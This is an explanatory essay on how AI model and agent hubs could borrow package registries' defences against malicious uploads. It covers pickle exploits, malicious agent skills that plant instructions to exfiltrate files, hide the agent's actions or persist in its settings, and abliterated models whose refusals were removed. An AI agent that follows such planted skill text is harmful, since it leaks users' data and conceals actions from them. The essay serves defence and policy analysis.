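# Lessons from package registries for handling unsafe uploads on AI model and agent hubs

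## What the hubs distribute and how an upload does harm

A package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, is a public service from which programs automatically download software that other people have published. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, is a public service that hosts trained AI models, datasets and demo applications uploaded by its users. An agent hub, such as ClawHub, is a public catalogue of skills, plugins or tool servers that AI agents can install. An agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and use online services on a person's behalf. Almost anyone can publish on these services, and some uploads steal passwords, give strangers access to a computer or help their users harm third parties.

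Package registries have fought malicious uploads for about a decade, while ClawHub became popular only in early 2026. AI hub operators can copy many of the registries' measures, including account protection and malware scanning. Whether a measure works on an AI hub depends largely on what an upload does on a user's machine, which differs among packages, models and skills.

### Who publishes, who installs, and how much

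When GitHub bought npm, it promised that the public registry would always be free for developers (GitHub, 2020). The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit, runs PyPI. New packages on both registries go live without human review. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts their "light pre-checks" with the manual review at CRAN, the archive for the statistics language R, and at Apple's App Store.

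Each package has a manifest, a machine-readable file that lists the package's name, version and dependencies (the other packages it needs). A developer who downloads one package therefore also gets its dependencies and their dependencies, often dozens of packages by people the developer has never heard of. Companies' build systems repeat the whole download many times a day with nobody watching.

This automation explains why download counts are so high. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) puts 2025 downloads at 9.8 trillion across npm, PyPI, Maven Central (for Java) and NuGet (for Microsoft's .NET), though redundant downloads and synthetic traffic inflate the total. PyPI alone added more than 130,000 projects and 3.9 million files that year and served an average of 81,000 requests a second, according to PyPI (2025). npm had passed one million packages by 2019, according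 to Snyk's *npm passes the 1 millionth package milestone! What can we learn?* (2019).

Malware has grown too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* reports that Sonatype, which sells protection against malware, counted 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025. That is more than a third of the 1.23 million the company has logged since 2019. PyPI's administrators handled just over 2,000 malware reports in 2025. Such totals depend heavily on the registry, on whether packages or reports are counted, and on the definition of malicious.

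Hugging Face has less traffic but is no longer small. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced in September 2026 that NVIDIA had agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion, reported more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. A person usually picks a model by name, and a software library fetches its files on first use, without an installer adding a hundred further models. This looser arrangement leaves poor records. Pautsch and colleagues point out that a model's description page may mention the libraries, earlier models or datasets behind it, but the hub neither requires such links nor standardizes their format. An operator who finds a bad model therefore cannot simply look up everything that other people have built on it.

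Agent hubs have grown fastest. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 listings on ClawHub in March 2026, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in mid-July. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, crawled 85,130 skills there for a study that appeared in November. The same study puts SkillsMP at over four million skill files, but that catalogue indexes files kept in their authors' own code repositories, so the two figures measure different things. In Xiong and Zhang's June data, the top tenth of ClawHub skills drew 47% of downloads, and 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, so users will usually find no sign that anyone else has read a skill.

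The installer does not have to be a person either. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that ClawHub serves, can browse the catalogue for skills itself, according to Drew's *How OpenClaw Learns New Things*. One user has published a skill that recommends other skills, ClawHub's *Awesome OpenClaw Skills Directory*, which covers 5,494 of them. Its recommended installation method is a single command beginning with `npx`, which downloads software from npm and runs it, so this route into an agent hub goes through a package registry first.

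### From download to damage

An npm package can include an install script, which is code that runs automatically during installation. When a user runs `npm install` with a package's name, the installer reads the manifest to work out which versions of which dependencies it needs, then downloads and unpacks the archives. It then checks each manifest for an install script and traditionally runs any it finds with all of the user's permissions. Install scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's machine, but a dishonest author can use one to send the user's files to a server, even if the user never opens the package.

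Some installers, such as pnpm, now don't run install scripts unless the user allows them, but code in the package still runs when a program imports it. In Python, a source package can likewise run code during installation, through a `setup.py` file that runs while the installer builds the package. A ready-built package runs no code until a program imports it.

Shai-Hulud 2.0, malware that spread itself through npm in November 2025, shows how an attacker can use those few seconds to steal credentials. The security company Netskope analyzed the payload and found that it searches environment variables and configuration files for GitHub tokens, collects credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, and reads npm publishing tokens from the file where developers keep them. It then downloads TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for finding secrets, and uses it to scan the disk. The npm tokens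 mattered most for its spread because anyone who holds one can publish infected versions of the victim's packages.

**A model in a pickle, or with custom code.** A model consists mostly of weights, which are long arrays of numbers learned in training. Many models reach the user as a pickle, a Python file format that holds a sequence of instructions for rebuilding a saved object. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. The function normally reassembles an array, but an attacker can instead name the function that passes commands to the operating system and supply a malicious command as its argument.

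When the user's program requests the model, the library downloads the file and the loader follows the file's instructions in order, including the one that runs the command. The loader can still return a fully working model, so the user sees nothing odd. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used library for such files, restrict by default which functions a pickle can reference.

Two other formats leave out the instructions. A safetensors file has a short header listing the name, type, shape and position of each array, followed by the raw numbers. GGUF, which is popular for running models on ordinary computers, stores the weights in one file with settings such as the template that arranges a conversation before the model reads it. Neither format includes a step that calls a function chosen by the uploader. However, an attacker can still exploit a bug in the program that reads the file, and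 the text of a GGUF conversation template affects what the model does.

Loading a model can still run its uploader's code even if the weights are in safetensors. A model with an unusual design may need Python files that Hugging Face's `transformers` library lacks, and the uploader can put them beside the weights. The user has to agree to use them by setting the `trust_remote_code` option. The library then downloads and imports the files, which runs whatever code they contain.

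A **skill** is a folder of written instructions that tells an agent how to do a task. Its main file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a description and continues in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, describes three stages of loading. When the agent starts, it reads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments) each. When a user's request seems to match a skill, the agent reads that skill's entire SKILL.md. It opens the other files and runs the scripts only as the task requires.

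A scanner that looks for executable code may find none in a harmful skill. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheets and whose last written step is to upload the spreadsheet to an outside address for "validation". The agent, which has permission to use the network, follows the step and sends the file.

The damage such a sentence can do depends on the agent. Xiong and Zhang stress that the same text can have different powers on different machines, because the software around the agent controls which tools it may use. The standard also has an experimental field in which a skill's author lists tools that the agent may use without asking. Where an agent honours that field, authors can grant permissions to their own skills.

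Mentions of sensitive operations are too common to single out suspicious skills. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of the June listings for signs of shell commands, network access, credentials and similar powers, and found at least one in 85% of the skills they could read. A match shows which words a skill contains, not what the skill does when an agent follows it. But a rule against skills that touch credentials or the command line would remove most of the listings.

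Agent hubs also list tool servers, which are programs that offer an agent functions to call, such as searching a database or sending a message, usually through the Model Context Protocol. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, distinguishes tools from skills. A tool performs one fixed operation, while a skill combines operations and includes the conditions for starting and stopping. A tool server gives an attacker both routes, because its code runs on a computer and the agent reads its function descriptions as text.

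### Four kinds of unsafe upload

Some attackers publish malware as a new project. They open an account, invent a project or imitate the name of a known one, and wait for people to install it. The best-known case on an agent hub is ClawHavoc, a campaign against ClawHub that came to light in February 2026. Jiang and colleagues report that it involved nearly 1,200 malicious skills, which stole API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser passwords.

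An attacker can take over a trusted project by getting the login or token of a maintainer, a person entitled to publish new versions, and then release a malicious version under the project's name. Shai-Hulud worked this way. The victims, or their build systems, only updated something they already used, so they made no careless choice.

An upload can contain *instructions that turn an agent against its user*, as the spreadsheet skill did. Something similar happened on npm in August 2025, when attackers who had taken over Nx, a popular package, used its install script to prompt AI coding assistants already on the victim's machine to search for secrets. Ordinary malicious code delivered that prompt, whereas a skill can do the harm with text alone.

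*Some models harm others by working as advertised*, without deceiving the person who downloads them. For example, an image model tuned to produce sexual pictures of a particular real woman works as its page describes and harms her. This category also includes some uses of abliterated models, which are open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) that somebody has edited so that they no longer refuse harmful requests.

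For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) wanted thousands of sample attacks to test malware scanners. An ordinary model refused most of the requests, so they had an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-35B write the samples. A criminal could have downloaded the same file and gained the same ability. A malware scan of the file would not distinguish between these uses, because the file contains no malware.

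| Kind of upload | Have package registries met it? | What is different on AI hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Malware published as new | Yes, in very large numbers | It can hide in a pickle, in a model's custom code or in a skill's setup instructions |
| A trusted project taken over | Yes, including outbreaks that spread by themselves | Little in the method; the bad version may be a model or a set of instructions |
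| Text that turns an agent against its user | Only at the edges, as in the Nx case | Largely new: the text alone can do the harm |
| A model that harms others by working as advertised | Only distantly, in attack tools that security testers also use | Largely new: the downloader is content and the victim is someone else |

One upload can fall under two headings. For example, a skill may contain plain text that persuades an agent to install ordinary malware. This combination is the most common kind of harmful upload anyone has caught.

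### What the malicious skills caught so far contain

Besides their synthetic samples, Guo and colleagues collected 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. The skill offers something useful, but its instructions require the user or agent to first install a helper, often with a name resembling "openclaw-agent", and the helper is malware. The remaining skills mostly stole credentials, copied out data or sought higher privileges on the machine, as malicious packages have done for years. One skill, math-calculator, contained a reverse shell, which is code that gives a remote attacker a command line on the victim's computer. The shell's code matched the code in the `setup.py` of a malicious PyPI package, pyconau-funtimes, except for the attacker's address. Guo and colleagues conclude that most of the sample is supply-chain abuse carried over to a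 new setting.

The 86.3% is a share of uploads, and the share among distinct attacks could be quite different. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 skills. The researchers had started from public reports of attacks and then gathered other uploads by the same accounts, which favours large, conspicuous campaigns. When Yang and colleagues rechecked the collection in November 2026, they removed duplicates, which cut it from 703 skills to 193. They confirmed 148 of these as malicious and judged the rest benign, merely risky or impossible to classify. Less conspicuous attacks are probably under-represented as well, since most scanners catch hostile text less reliably than hostile code.

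How to classify the fake prerequisite is also open to argument. Guo and colleagues count it as impersonation of a software dependency, and they describe prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that a model reads, as nearly absent from the sample. Yet their own example of prompt injection is a skill called google-workspace, whose "Prerequisites" section gets the agent to download and run openclaw-agent. The payload is conventional malware, but it is delivered through text that misleads an agent, and both readings are useful to a hub operator. Knowledge from package registries should help a great deal in recognising the helper program, but rather less in recognising the paragraph that recommends it. That limitation matters more because the helper is often hosted on another website, where the hub cannot inspect or delete it.

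The timing of the attack has changed most. A malicious package usually runs when someone installs or imports it, while a malicious skill acts in the middle of a job, after the user has asked for something and while the agent is looking for a way to deliver it. Guo and colleagues describe how this lets an attacker pass off hostile steps as progress: reading credentials is presented as setting up a login, collecting files as gathering context, and running a command as starting a helper. A user asked for permission at that point has good reason to agree.

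The timing also makes a skill harder to test. To observe their synthetic attacks, Guo and colleagues had to install each skill in a sealed environment, give an agent a request that fitted the skill's advertised purpose, and record what the agent did. Attacks in code produced the expected evidence 94.5% of the time, and attacks in instructions 75.8%. The 75.8% overstates how often the attacks succeeded, because it includes cases in which the agent noticed the hostile instruction and refused. An install script does much the same thing on every compatible machine, but a hostile instruction may work on one model and fail on another, so a clean test with one agent is weak evidence that a skill is safe with others.

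Twelve of the 703 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent itself, and Guo and colleagues find no equivalent of these attacks in package malware. One skill rewrote the agent's statement of its own purpose so that the agent would serve the attacker's project and spread it to other agents. Another opened with a mandatory policy that forbade the agent to explain what it was doing. A third, project-init, added an entry to the settings file of the coding agent Claude Code, so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting project-init from the hub, or even from the user's own skills folder, would leave that entry in place.

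## Deciding which uploads to forbid

A hub operator needs written rules before anyone can scan for violations or remove them. Package registries settled years ago on a first rule that hardly anyone disputes, which is that the operator removes code that attacks the person who installs it. adamcysec, in *PyPI's Terms of Use*, quotes the definition of malware in PEP 541, a Python community document on which projects PyPI will remove. The definition covers any project "designed to exploit or harm systems or users directly", as well as those that copy out data or help an attacker control infected machines remotely. npm bans viruses, worms, rootkits, back doors and spyware in similar terms.

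This rule works unchanged on a model hub. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a researcher called Root0ne scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. One account had advertised two of them as "uncensored" and hidden a Windows program behind the weights. Hugging Face disabled the five models after 2,428 downloads. The trojan was reason enough to disable the models, so nobody had to decide whether uncensored models belong on the hub.

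### Security tools, and why registries are strict about them

The rule is harder to apply to dual-use software, which both defenders and attackers use. A penetration-testing tool, for example, breaks into systems so that their owners can find the weak points, but it can look just like malware to a scanner.

GitHub, which hosts source code and owns npm, allows people to post exploits and malware for research because it thinks publication helps defenders. If attackers abuse a posted exploit very widely, GitHub may restrict that copy, usually by putting it behind a login. It makes these restrictions temporary where it can and allows appeals.

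PyPI adapted its policy from GitHub's, but it bans "content that is used for research into vulnerabilities, malware, or exploits", which GitHub allows. PyPI's reason is that people use it to install and run code, not to study it. The resulting policy is contradictory because PyPI kept GitHub's definition of technical harm, which excludes content that had a dual-use purpose before the abuse began, and then added a sentence banning dual-use content. A password-testing tool could therefore be allowed under one line and banned under the other. PyPI also treats its moderation decisions as permanent, so the tool's developer could not settle the question by appealing.

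npm takes a middle course. It bans malicious code even when someone submits it for research, but accepts tools "designed and documented explicitly to assist in security research". On 28 July 2026 npm turned this exception into a procedure. The maintainer of a dual-use package must declare it in the manifest and add a text file named DISCLOSURE, which explains what the tool can do and what its legitimate use is. A person has to approve each release with a second login factor. Later versions cannot drop the declaration unless npm's Trust & Safety team agrees.

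Declaring a package as dual-use does not guarantee publication, and malware remains forbidden whatever its author declares. Publishers of blocked packages may get a notice with an option to appeal, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). npm is phasing in the declaration requirement and emailing affected maintainers, so it is too early to judge how many legitimate tools the procedure keeps from being wrongly blocked.

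npm justifies the extra demands by the way people receive packages. Computers usually install and run them automatically, often as dependencies of dependencies, whereas a visitor to GitHub browses. The strictness therefore protects people who would otherwise run an attack tool without knowing they had it.

That reason applies to skills, which some agents find and install themselves, but much less to models. Someone who downloads an abliterated model has usually picked it by name because they want it. Any case for forbidding the model has to rest on harm to other people, and the registries have little experience writing rules about that kind of harm.

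### What Hugging Face's policy says about abliterated models

Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests. As a model reads a request, it computes long lists of numbers, and in 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed that refusals depend on one direction in the space of those numbers. Abliteration edits the model's weights so that it can no longer represent that direction. This requires no further training, and the edited file does not harm the computer that loads it.

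The number of such models depends on the definition. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted more than 6,500 in July with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which is named after a tool that automates the edit.

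In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models by tracing which models and datasets others were built from. Their total includes models that never learned to refuse, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had over 19 million downloads. Banning every model that lacks refusals would therefore remove base models that much ordinary work relies on. It would be far narrower to ban only models whose refusals someone has removed.

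Lin and colleagues take it that uploading an uncensored model breaks Hugging Face's content policy. The wording gives them only partial support. ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, a page from a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces the two bans that come closest:

- a ban on anything "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to computer systems;
- a ban on content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code", with malware, trojans and viruses as examples.

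The first ban depends on what an upload was designed to do. Someone who abliterates a general-purpose model wants it to answer any question, and breaking into computers is only one possible topic. The second ban fits a program better than a model, because a model attempts nothing until someone prompts it. If "generate" means "can generate when asked", the ban also covers every good coding model, including those that refuse openly criminal requests but can be made to comply by a harmless-sounding one.

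Another clause comes closer to covering abliteration. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes it as requiring uploaders to minimise the risk that content "could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material". This duty applies whatever the uploader intends. Removing a model's refusals increases the risk, so an uploader who does this has probably not met the duty. But the clause does not mention hacking, and ConductAtlas indexes it as an obligation on Australian users, so it may apply less widely than its wording suggests.

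Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories as machine learning develops. ConductAtlas points out that this clause sets no criteria, process or notice requirement. It would let the company remove almost any abliterated model, and uploaders cannot tell from it in advance which ones.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name described it as abliterated for offensive cyber. It left up the same uploader's other abliterated GLM-5.3, though users must accept conditions before downloading the files. It also left up another account's version, which is described on its page as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and whose creators claim to have tested it by generating keyloggers and ransomware. Stokel-Walker asked the company why it had removed only the first, and got no answer.

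The first pair suggests that staff acted on the label. But the second version had much the same label and remained available, which a rule about labels cannot explain. Perhaps nobody had reported it.

### Inconsistent removals under clear rules

Some inconsistencies would have occurred even with better wording. While Joe Biden was president, Hugging Face removed several models that could make a synthetic Xi Jinping sing. A co-founder who removed one of them said that making models for political purposes broke the terms of the underlying software, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. Both reasons applied equally to models of a singing Biden, which were still online, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

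404 Media published its findings weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site, and it raised the possibility that the company was enforcing its rules selectively in Xi's favour. The removals may instead reflect which models users reported, since Lin and colleagues describe Hugging Face as stepping in only after a user report. Both explanations fit the known facts, and an outsider can't choose between them unless the hub publishes its reasons.

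Enforcement is similarly uneven for sexual deepfakes, although the rule is much clearer. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes Hugging Face's ban on sexual content "created without explicit consent" and on any sexual content involving minors. Yet in July 2025 reporters found dozens of files on the hub for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Many were LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt an image model to a particular subject, and their names made their purpose clear. A model that produced a sexualised, teenage-looking likeness of one actress had been up for almost five months.

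Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the reporters sent Hugging Face the addresses of the files, and the company removed only some of them. It did not ban the accounts that had uploaded most of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how much of this material was copied from what Civitai, another model site, had already banned. Hugging Face had a clear rule and knew where the files were, but it did not fully enforce the rule.

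### The AI Forensics test of undressing models

Most tools that can undress a person in a photograph are general image editors, unlike a LoRA of a named actress, which has a single use. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study by the European research group AI Forensics, examined how freely Hugging Face offers these editors. It began with Spaces, the hub's demo applications that let visitors run a model from their browser. On 25 June 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these contained a check on the output, and none checked the user's request or photograph.

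A missing filter matters little if the model behind the Space won't make such pictures. The researchers therefore identified the models behind the top Spaces in Hugging Face's "Image Editing" category, using the default ranking by relevance. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to show the same person topless, with the same pose and face. They did not try to get around refusals. Seven of the nine models complied.

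Testing nine models with one prompt cannot establish a rate for the whole hub, but the selection matches what a casual visitor sees first, and the test needed no skill. The test measured only capability. A model that edits images and follows instructions well will also follow this prompt unless somebody has prevented it, so the result does not mean that seven developers set out to build undressing tools.

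Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces, with no sexual branding, and logged a week of requests to find out what visitors ask for. Every user got an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 distinct submissions, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Women made up 95% of the people targeted. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, the target was a minor.

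Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because the ones they studied did not advertise sexual content. But the true share may be lower, since people who get an error may reword their request and try again, and removing exact duplicates would not catch these repeats. A language model classified the requests, with manual checks on a sample, and the researchers could not tell how many of the pictured people were real. Even if the true share were half as large, sexual requests would still be a common use of these tools.

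AI Forensics announced on 5 August, on the project page for its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), that it had built a prototype to test whether an application can produce non-consensual intimate images. The group ran the prototype on Hugging Face Spaces and automatically identified those that could. Hugging Face could therefore look for such applications without waiting for reports.

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value of its content policy, including consent to how people's identities are represented. An operator can apply this to a LoRA that depicts one woman by asking whether she agreed to it. Consent is harder to apply to a general image editor, because no particular person is involved until a user uploads a photograph.

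For general editors, a rule about safeguards makes more sense than a ban. A Space runs on the hub's infrastructure, so Hugging Face could require its author to include an automatic check on each picture before the user sees it. Bouchaud and Semenzin found that the few Spaces with a check mostly used a ready-made one from the image model Stable Diffusion. In June 2026, the European Parliament similarly approved a ban on AI systems designed to make such images and on systems without reasonable safeguards against making them. However, anyone who downloads a model and runs it at home can remove this kind of safeguard.

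### Three tests for removal, applied to one model

An operator could judge an upload by its stated purpose, its measured capability, or the harm it is likely to do. The abliterated GLM-5.3 that stayed on Hugging Face after October is a good test of these criteria, because a nearly identical model did not stay up.

**Stated purpose.** The reviewer judges a model by its name, tags and description. Under this test, the hub keeps this model, because its name indicates that it has been abliterated but doesn't refer to attacks, and removes the version labelled for offensive cyber. The test takes little effort, and uploaders can apply it themselves before they publish. They can also evade it by changing the name, but they lose some of their audience if they drop words like "offensive", which people looking for a hacking model search for. npm's procedure for security tools also relies on stated purpose,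 but an honest description helps the publisher there, whereas a hub that removes models for their descriptions encourages uploaders to disclose less.

A hub can also decide by **measured capability**, where the reviewer ignores the description and runs the model. In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts and, in a separate set of tests with its safety restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request. The uploader of the trial model reports that it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. If the hub sets its limit on skill alone, the original GLM-5.3 also exceeds it, and the hub must remove a mainstream model. If the limit combines skill with willingness to comply with harmful requests, the hub can remove the abliterated version and keep the original, but users can then make the abliterated version again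 from the original.

Testing is also slow. Lin and colleagues estimated that each model would take at least ten minutes to install, and they gave up on testing the 700,000 language models that Hugging Face had in June 2024. Installation alone would have taken one machine more than 13 years. A hub has many machines and could start with the most downloaded models, but it could not test everything.

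**Likely harm.** The reviewer estimates what would happen with and without the upload on the hub. For the trial model, the reviewer asks who downloads it, how many of them could have made or found an equivalent, and what defenders would lose without it. These are the right questions, but there is little evidence to answer them. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, some of them for writing malicious code, and 32 related listings on three underground forums. Those figures prove criminal interest but don't measure how much crime depended on the hub. People also run these models on their own computers, where nobody can count the uses. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about the trial model, and its uploader could not have predicted the outcome.

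Applied to a wider set of uploads, the tests disagree mainly about general-purpose tools:

| Upload | Stated purpose | Measured capability | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated GLM-5.3, no mention of attacks | Keep | Remove, if willingness counts | Disputed |
| The same kind of model, labelled for offensive hacking | Remove | Remove, if willingness counts | Disputed, though the label attracts attackers |
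| Small abliterated model for writing fiction | Keep | Keep, if it is poor at dangerous tasks | Keep |
| LoRA for sexual images of a named woman without her consent | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| General image editor that undresses people on request | Keep | Remove or filter | Filter in Spaces; disputed for downloads |

When its community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers steps short of deletion: showing the model less prominently, asking the owner to make it private, putting access behind conditions, or disabling it. These steps suit the disputed entries, where a wrong deletion and a wrong approval would both do some harm. Hugging Face could delete the LoRA without trying them first. A published rule could allow quick removals based on stated purpose, reserve capability tests for the strongest and most popular models, and base the choice among the milder steps on likely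 harm.

### The case for hosting abliterated models, and the reply

Researchers and defenders use these models. *MalSkillBench* needed one to write its sample attacks. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said police might use one to simulate attacks.

Ordinary users complain that standard models refuse innocuous requests. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the abliteration tool Heretic, goes further and objects that a few companies decide what everyone else may ask. He says abliteration simply "turns a model into an answering machine".

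The practical argument for hosting these models is that removing them would achieve little because anyone can make them. According to NPR, Heretic needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Schwartz said the work once required a senior data scientist but now requires a laptop costing about $400.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can strip out safeguards themselves. But he told Stokel-Walker that this is still different from offering the finished models to everybody, and he called the hub's collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Many people who would download a ready-made file would never learn to produce one, however short the instructions. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the popular uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

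The claim that anyone can make an abliterated model also weakens the case for hosting them, because a researcher who can make one in minutes loses only minutes when the hub removes the finished copy. The claim is least true of the largest open-weight models, which matter most. A $400 laptop can handle a small model, but the largest do not fit on one, and editing them takes expensive hardware and some expertise, so a ready-made copy saves an attacker real work.

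This difference supports treating abliterated models according to their size and capability instead of as one class. Removing thousands of small ones would annoy their users and barely hinder criminals, who could replace them in an afternoon. Restricting the few that can write working exploits is more likely to help, at least until cheaper hardware can handle models of that size. Vetted researchers could still get those through gated access. Arditi, whose work made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether such models should be available.

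### Skills for attackers

Agent hubs face a smaller version of the same question, and the registries' answer is more useful to them. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces and reviewed 359 suspicious ones by hand. They called a skill malicious if it would harm the user who installs it, the user's environment or the agent's intended operation, and 131 met that definition. Another 80 contained offensive tools but did not target their own user, which brought the total to 211. A hub that removed all 211 under a malware rule would treat those 80 dual-use skills as attacks on their users.

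npm's declaration would transfer easily to such skills. A SKILL.md file already begins with a structured header, where an author could mark the skill as dual-use and state its legitimate purpose. The hub could then leave declared skills out of the results that agents search on their own, so that a penetration tester can still install one deliberately and an agent asked to "check the website" does not pick it up by accident.

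## Protecting the accounts of trusted publishers

A stolen maintainer account is worse than a new malicious package because the account's packages already have users, many of whom will receive the bad version automatically. npm projects usually accept a range of versions for each dependency. A project that lists a dependency as `^1.13.6` accepts anything from 1.13.6 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. If an attacker publishes 1.14.1, the project's next fresh install can fetch it, while a project that specifies exactly 0.30.3 keeps getting 0.30.3. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) uses these examples to help developers work out whether they were exposed when an attacker took over axios, a very popular package for making web requests.

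### Two takeovers on npm

Shai-Hulud, the self-spreading malware of 2025, started with credentials that earlier malware had stolen. According to ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025), the attacker used npm tokens leaked in the Nx attack a month earlier, and probably used leaked GitHub tokens to obtain more. The malware then spread using npm tokens it found on its victims' machines.

Scott Cooper, who maintains a colour library with about two million downloads a week, lost control of his packages through a project he had once worked on with others. The project's repository still held an npm token with broad publishing rights. The malware used a collaborator's account to add a workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically, and the workflow copied the token out. The attacker then published malicious versions of 20 packages without Cooper's password or second factor.

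GitHub learned of the outbreak on 14 September, removed the infected packages, and blocked new uploads containing known traces of the malware (GitHub, *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, 2025). Some infected versions had been available for six or seven hours. Safety's *"Shai-Hulud" NPM attack runs malicious GitHub Action* reports that people were still being compromised 17 hours after the packages appeared, because of cached copies and the workflows the malware had planted.

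Safety attributed 187 packages to this first wave, while GitHub's figure is more than 500. GitHub may have counted versions rather than packages, since Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* lists 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. The security company ReversingLabs puts the total including the November wave at more than 1,000 packages and an estimated 25,000 exposed GitHub repositories, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026).

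The axios attacker spent about two weeks targeting the package's lead maintainer. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's description of the attack. The attacker posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, with staff profiles and what looked like other open-source maintainers. During a later video meeting on Microsoft Teams, a message told the maintainer that something on the computer was out of date. The supposed update was a remote-access trojan, which lets an attacker control the computer.

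At 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026, the attacker published axios 1.14.1, followed about 40 minutes later by 0.30.4 for projects on the older release line. The attacker left the source code of 1.14.1 the same as the previous version's and only added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, whose install script downloaded another trojan. Few people had any reason to install plain-crypto-js itself, a day-old imitation of a known library, but axios has over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other packages depend on it.

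npm removed both versions at 03:15, which makes the exposure time, from upload until nobody could install the version, just under three hours for 1.14.1. At an even rate people download axios about 1.7 million times in that period, though many of those downloads would have been of older versions. The attacker's mistakes also limited the harm. Tafani-Dereeper found that the Linux trojan crashed in containers, the sealed environments in which many build systems run, though only after sending the attacker a list of the victim's files. He considers the attack unrelated to the one that hit LiteLLM and Telnyx earlier that month.

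Outsiders spotted the bad release within about 40 minutes. They reported it on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used the stolen account to delete the reports. A second maintainer noticed but had fewer permissions than the stolen account, so they could not lock it out and had to contact npm. A hub should let any maintainer freeze a project in an emergency, and the freeze should apply even to colleagues with higher permissions. A false alarm would delay a release by only a few hours.

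### Second factors and phishing-resistant keys

Registries started by protecting the login. GitHub has required a second factor from people who contribute code since March 2023, according to GitHub's *Requiring two-factor authentication in your organization*, and PyPI has required one from all its users since January 2024. Many people use a six-digit code from a phone app as their second factor, which stops an attacker who has only a password, perhaps from a leak at another site. It does not stop phishing, because a fake login page can collect the code too and relay it while it is still valid. In 2025, phishing led to malware in 18 packages maintained by Josh Junon, which together had over 2.5 billion downloads a week.

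Passkeys and hardware security keys resist phishing because they sign a challenge tied to the web address in the browser, so a signature made on a fake npm site won't work on the real one. In October 2025, npm stopped letting users set up codes from authenticator apps, and it plans to phase out existing setups. PyPI still accepts these codes but asks people who use them to confirm the login by email. PyPI reported that more than 52% of its active users had a phishing-resistant second factor by the end of 2025.

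The axios maintainer had two-factor authentication enabled and could not explain how the attacker got past it. One guess was that the attacker used a recovery code, which people save in case they lose their phone. An attacker who controls a maintainer's computer may not need to log in, because the maintainer may already be logged in.

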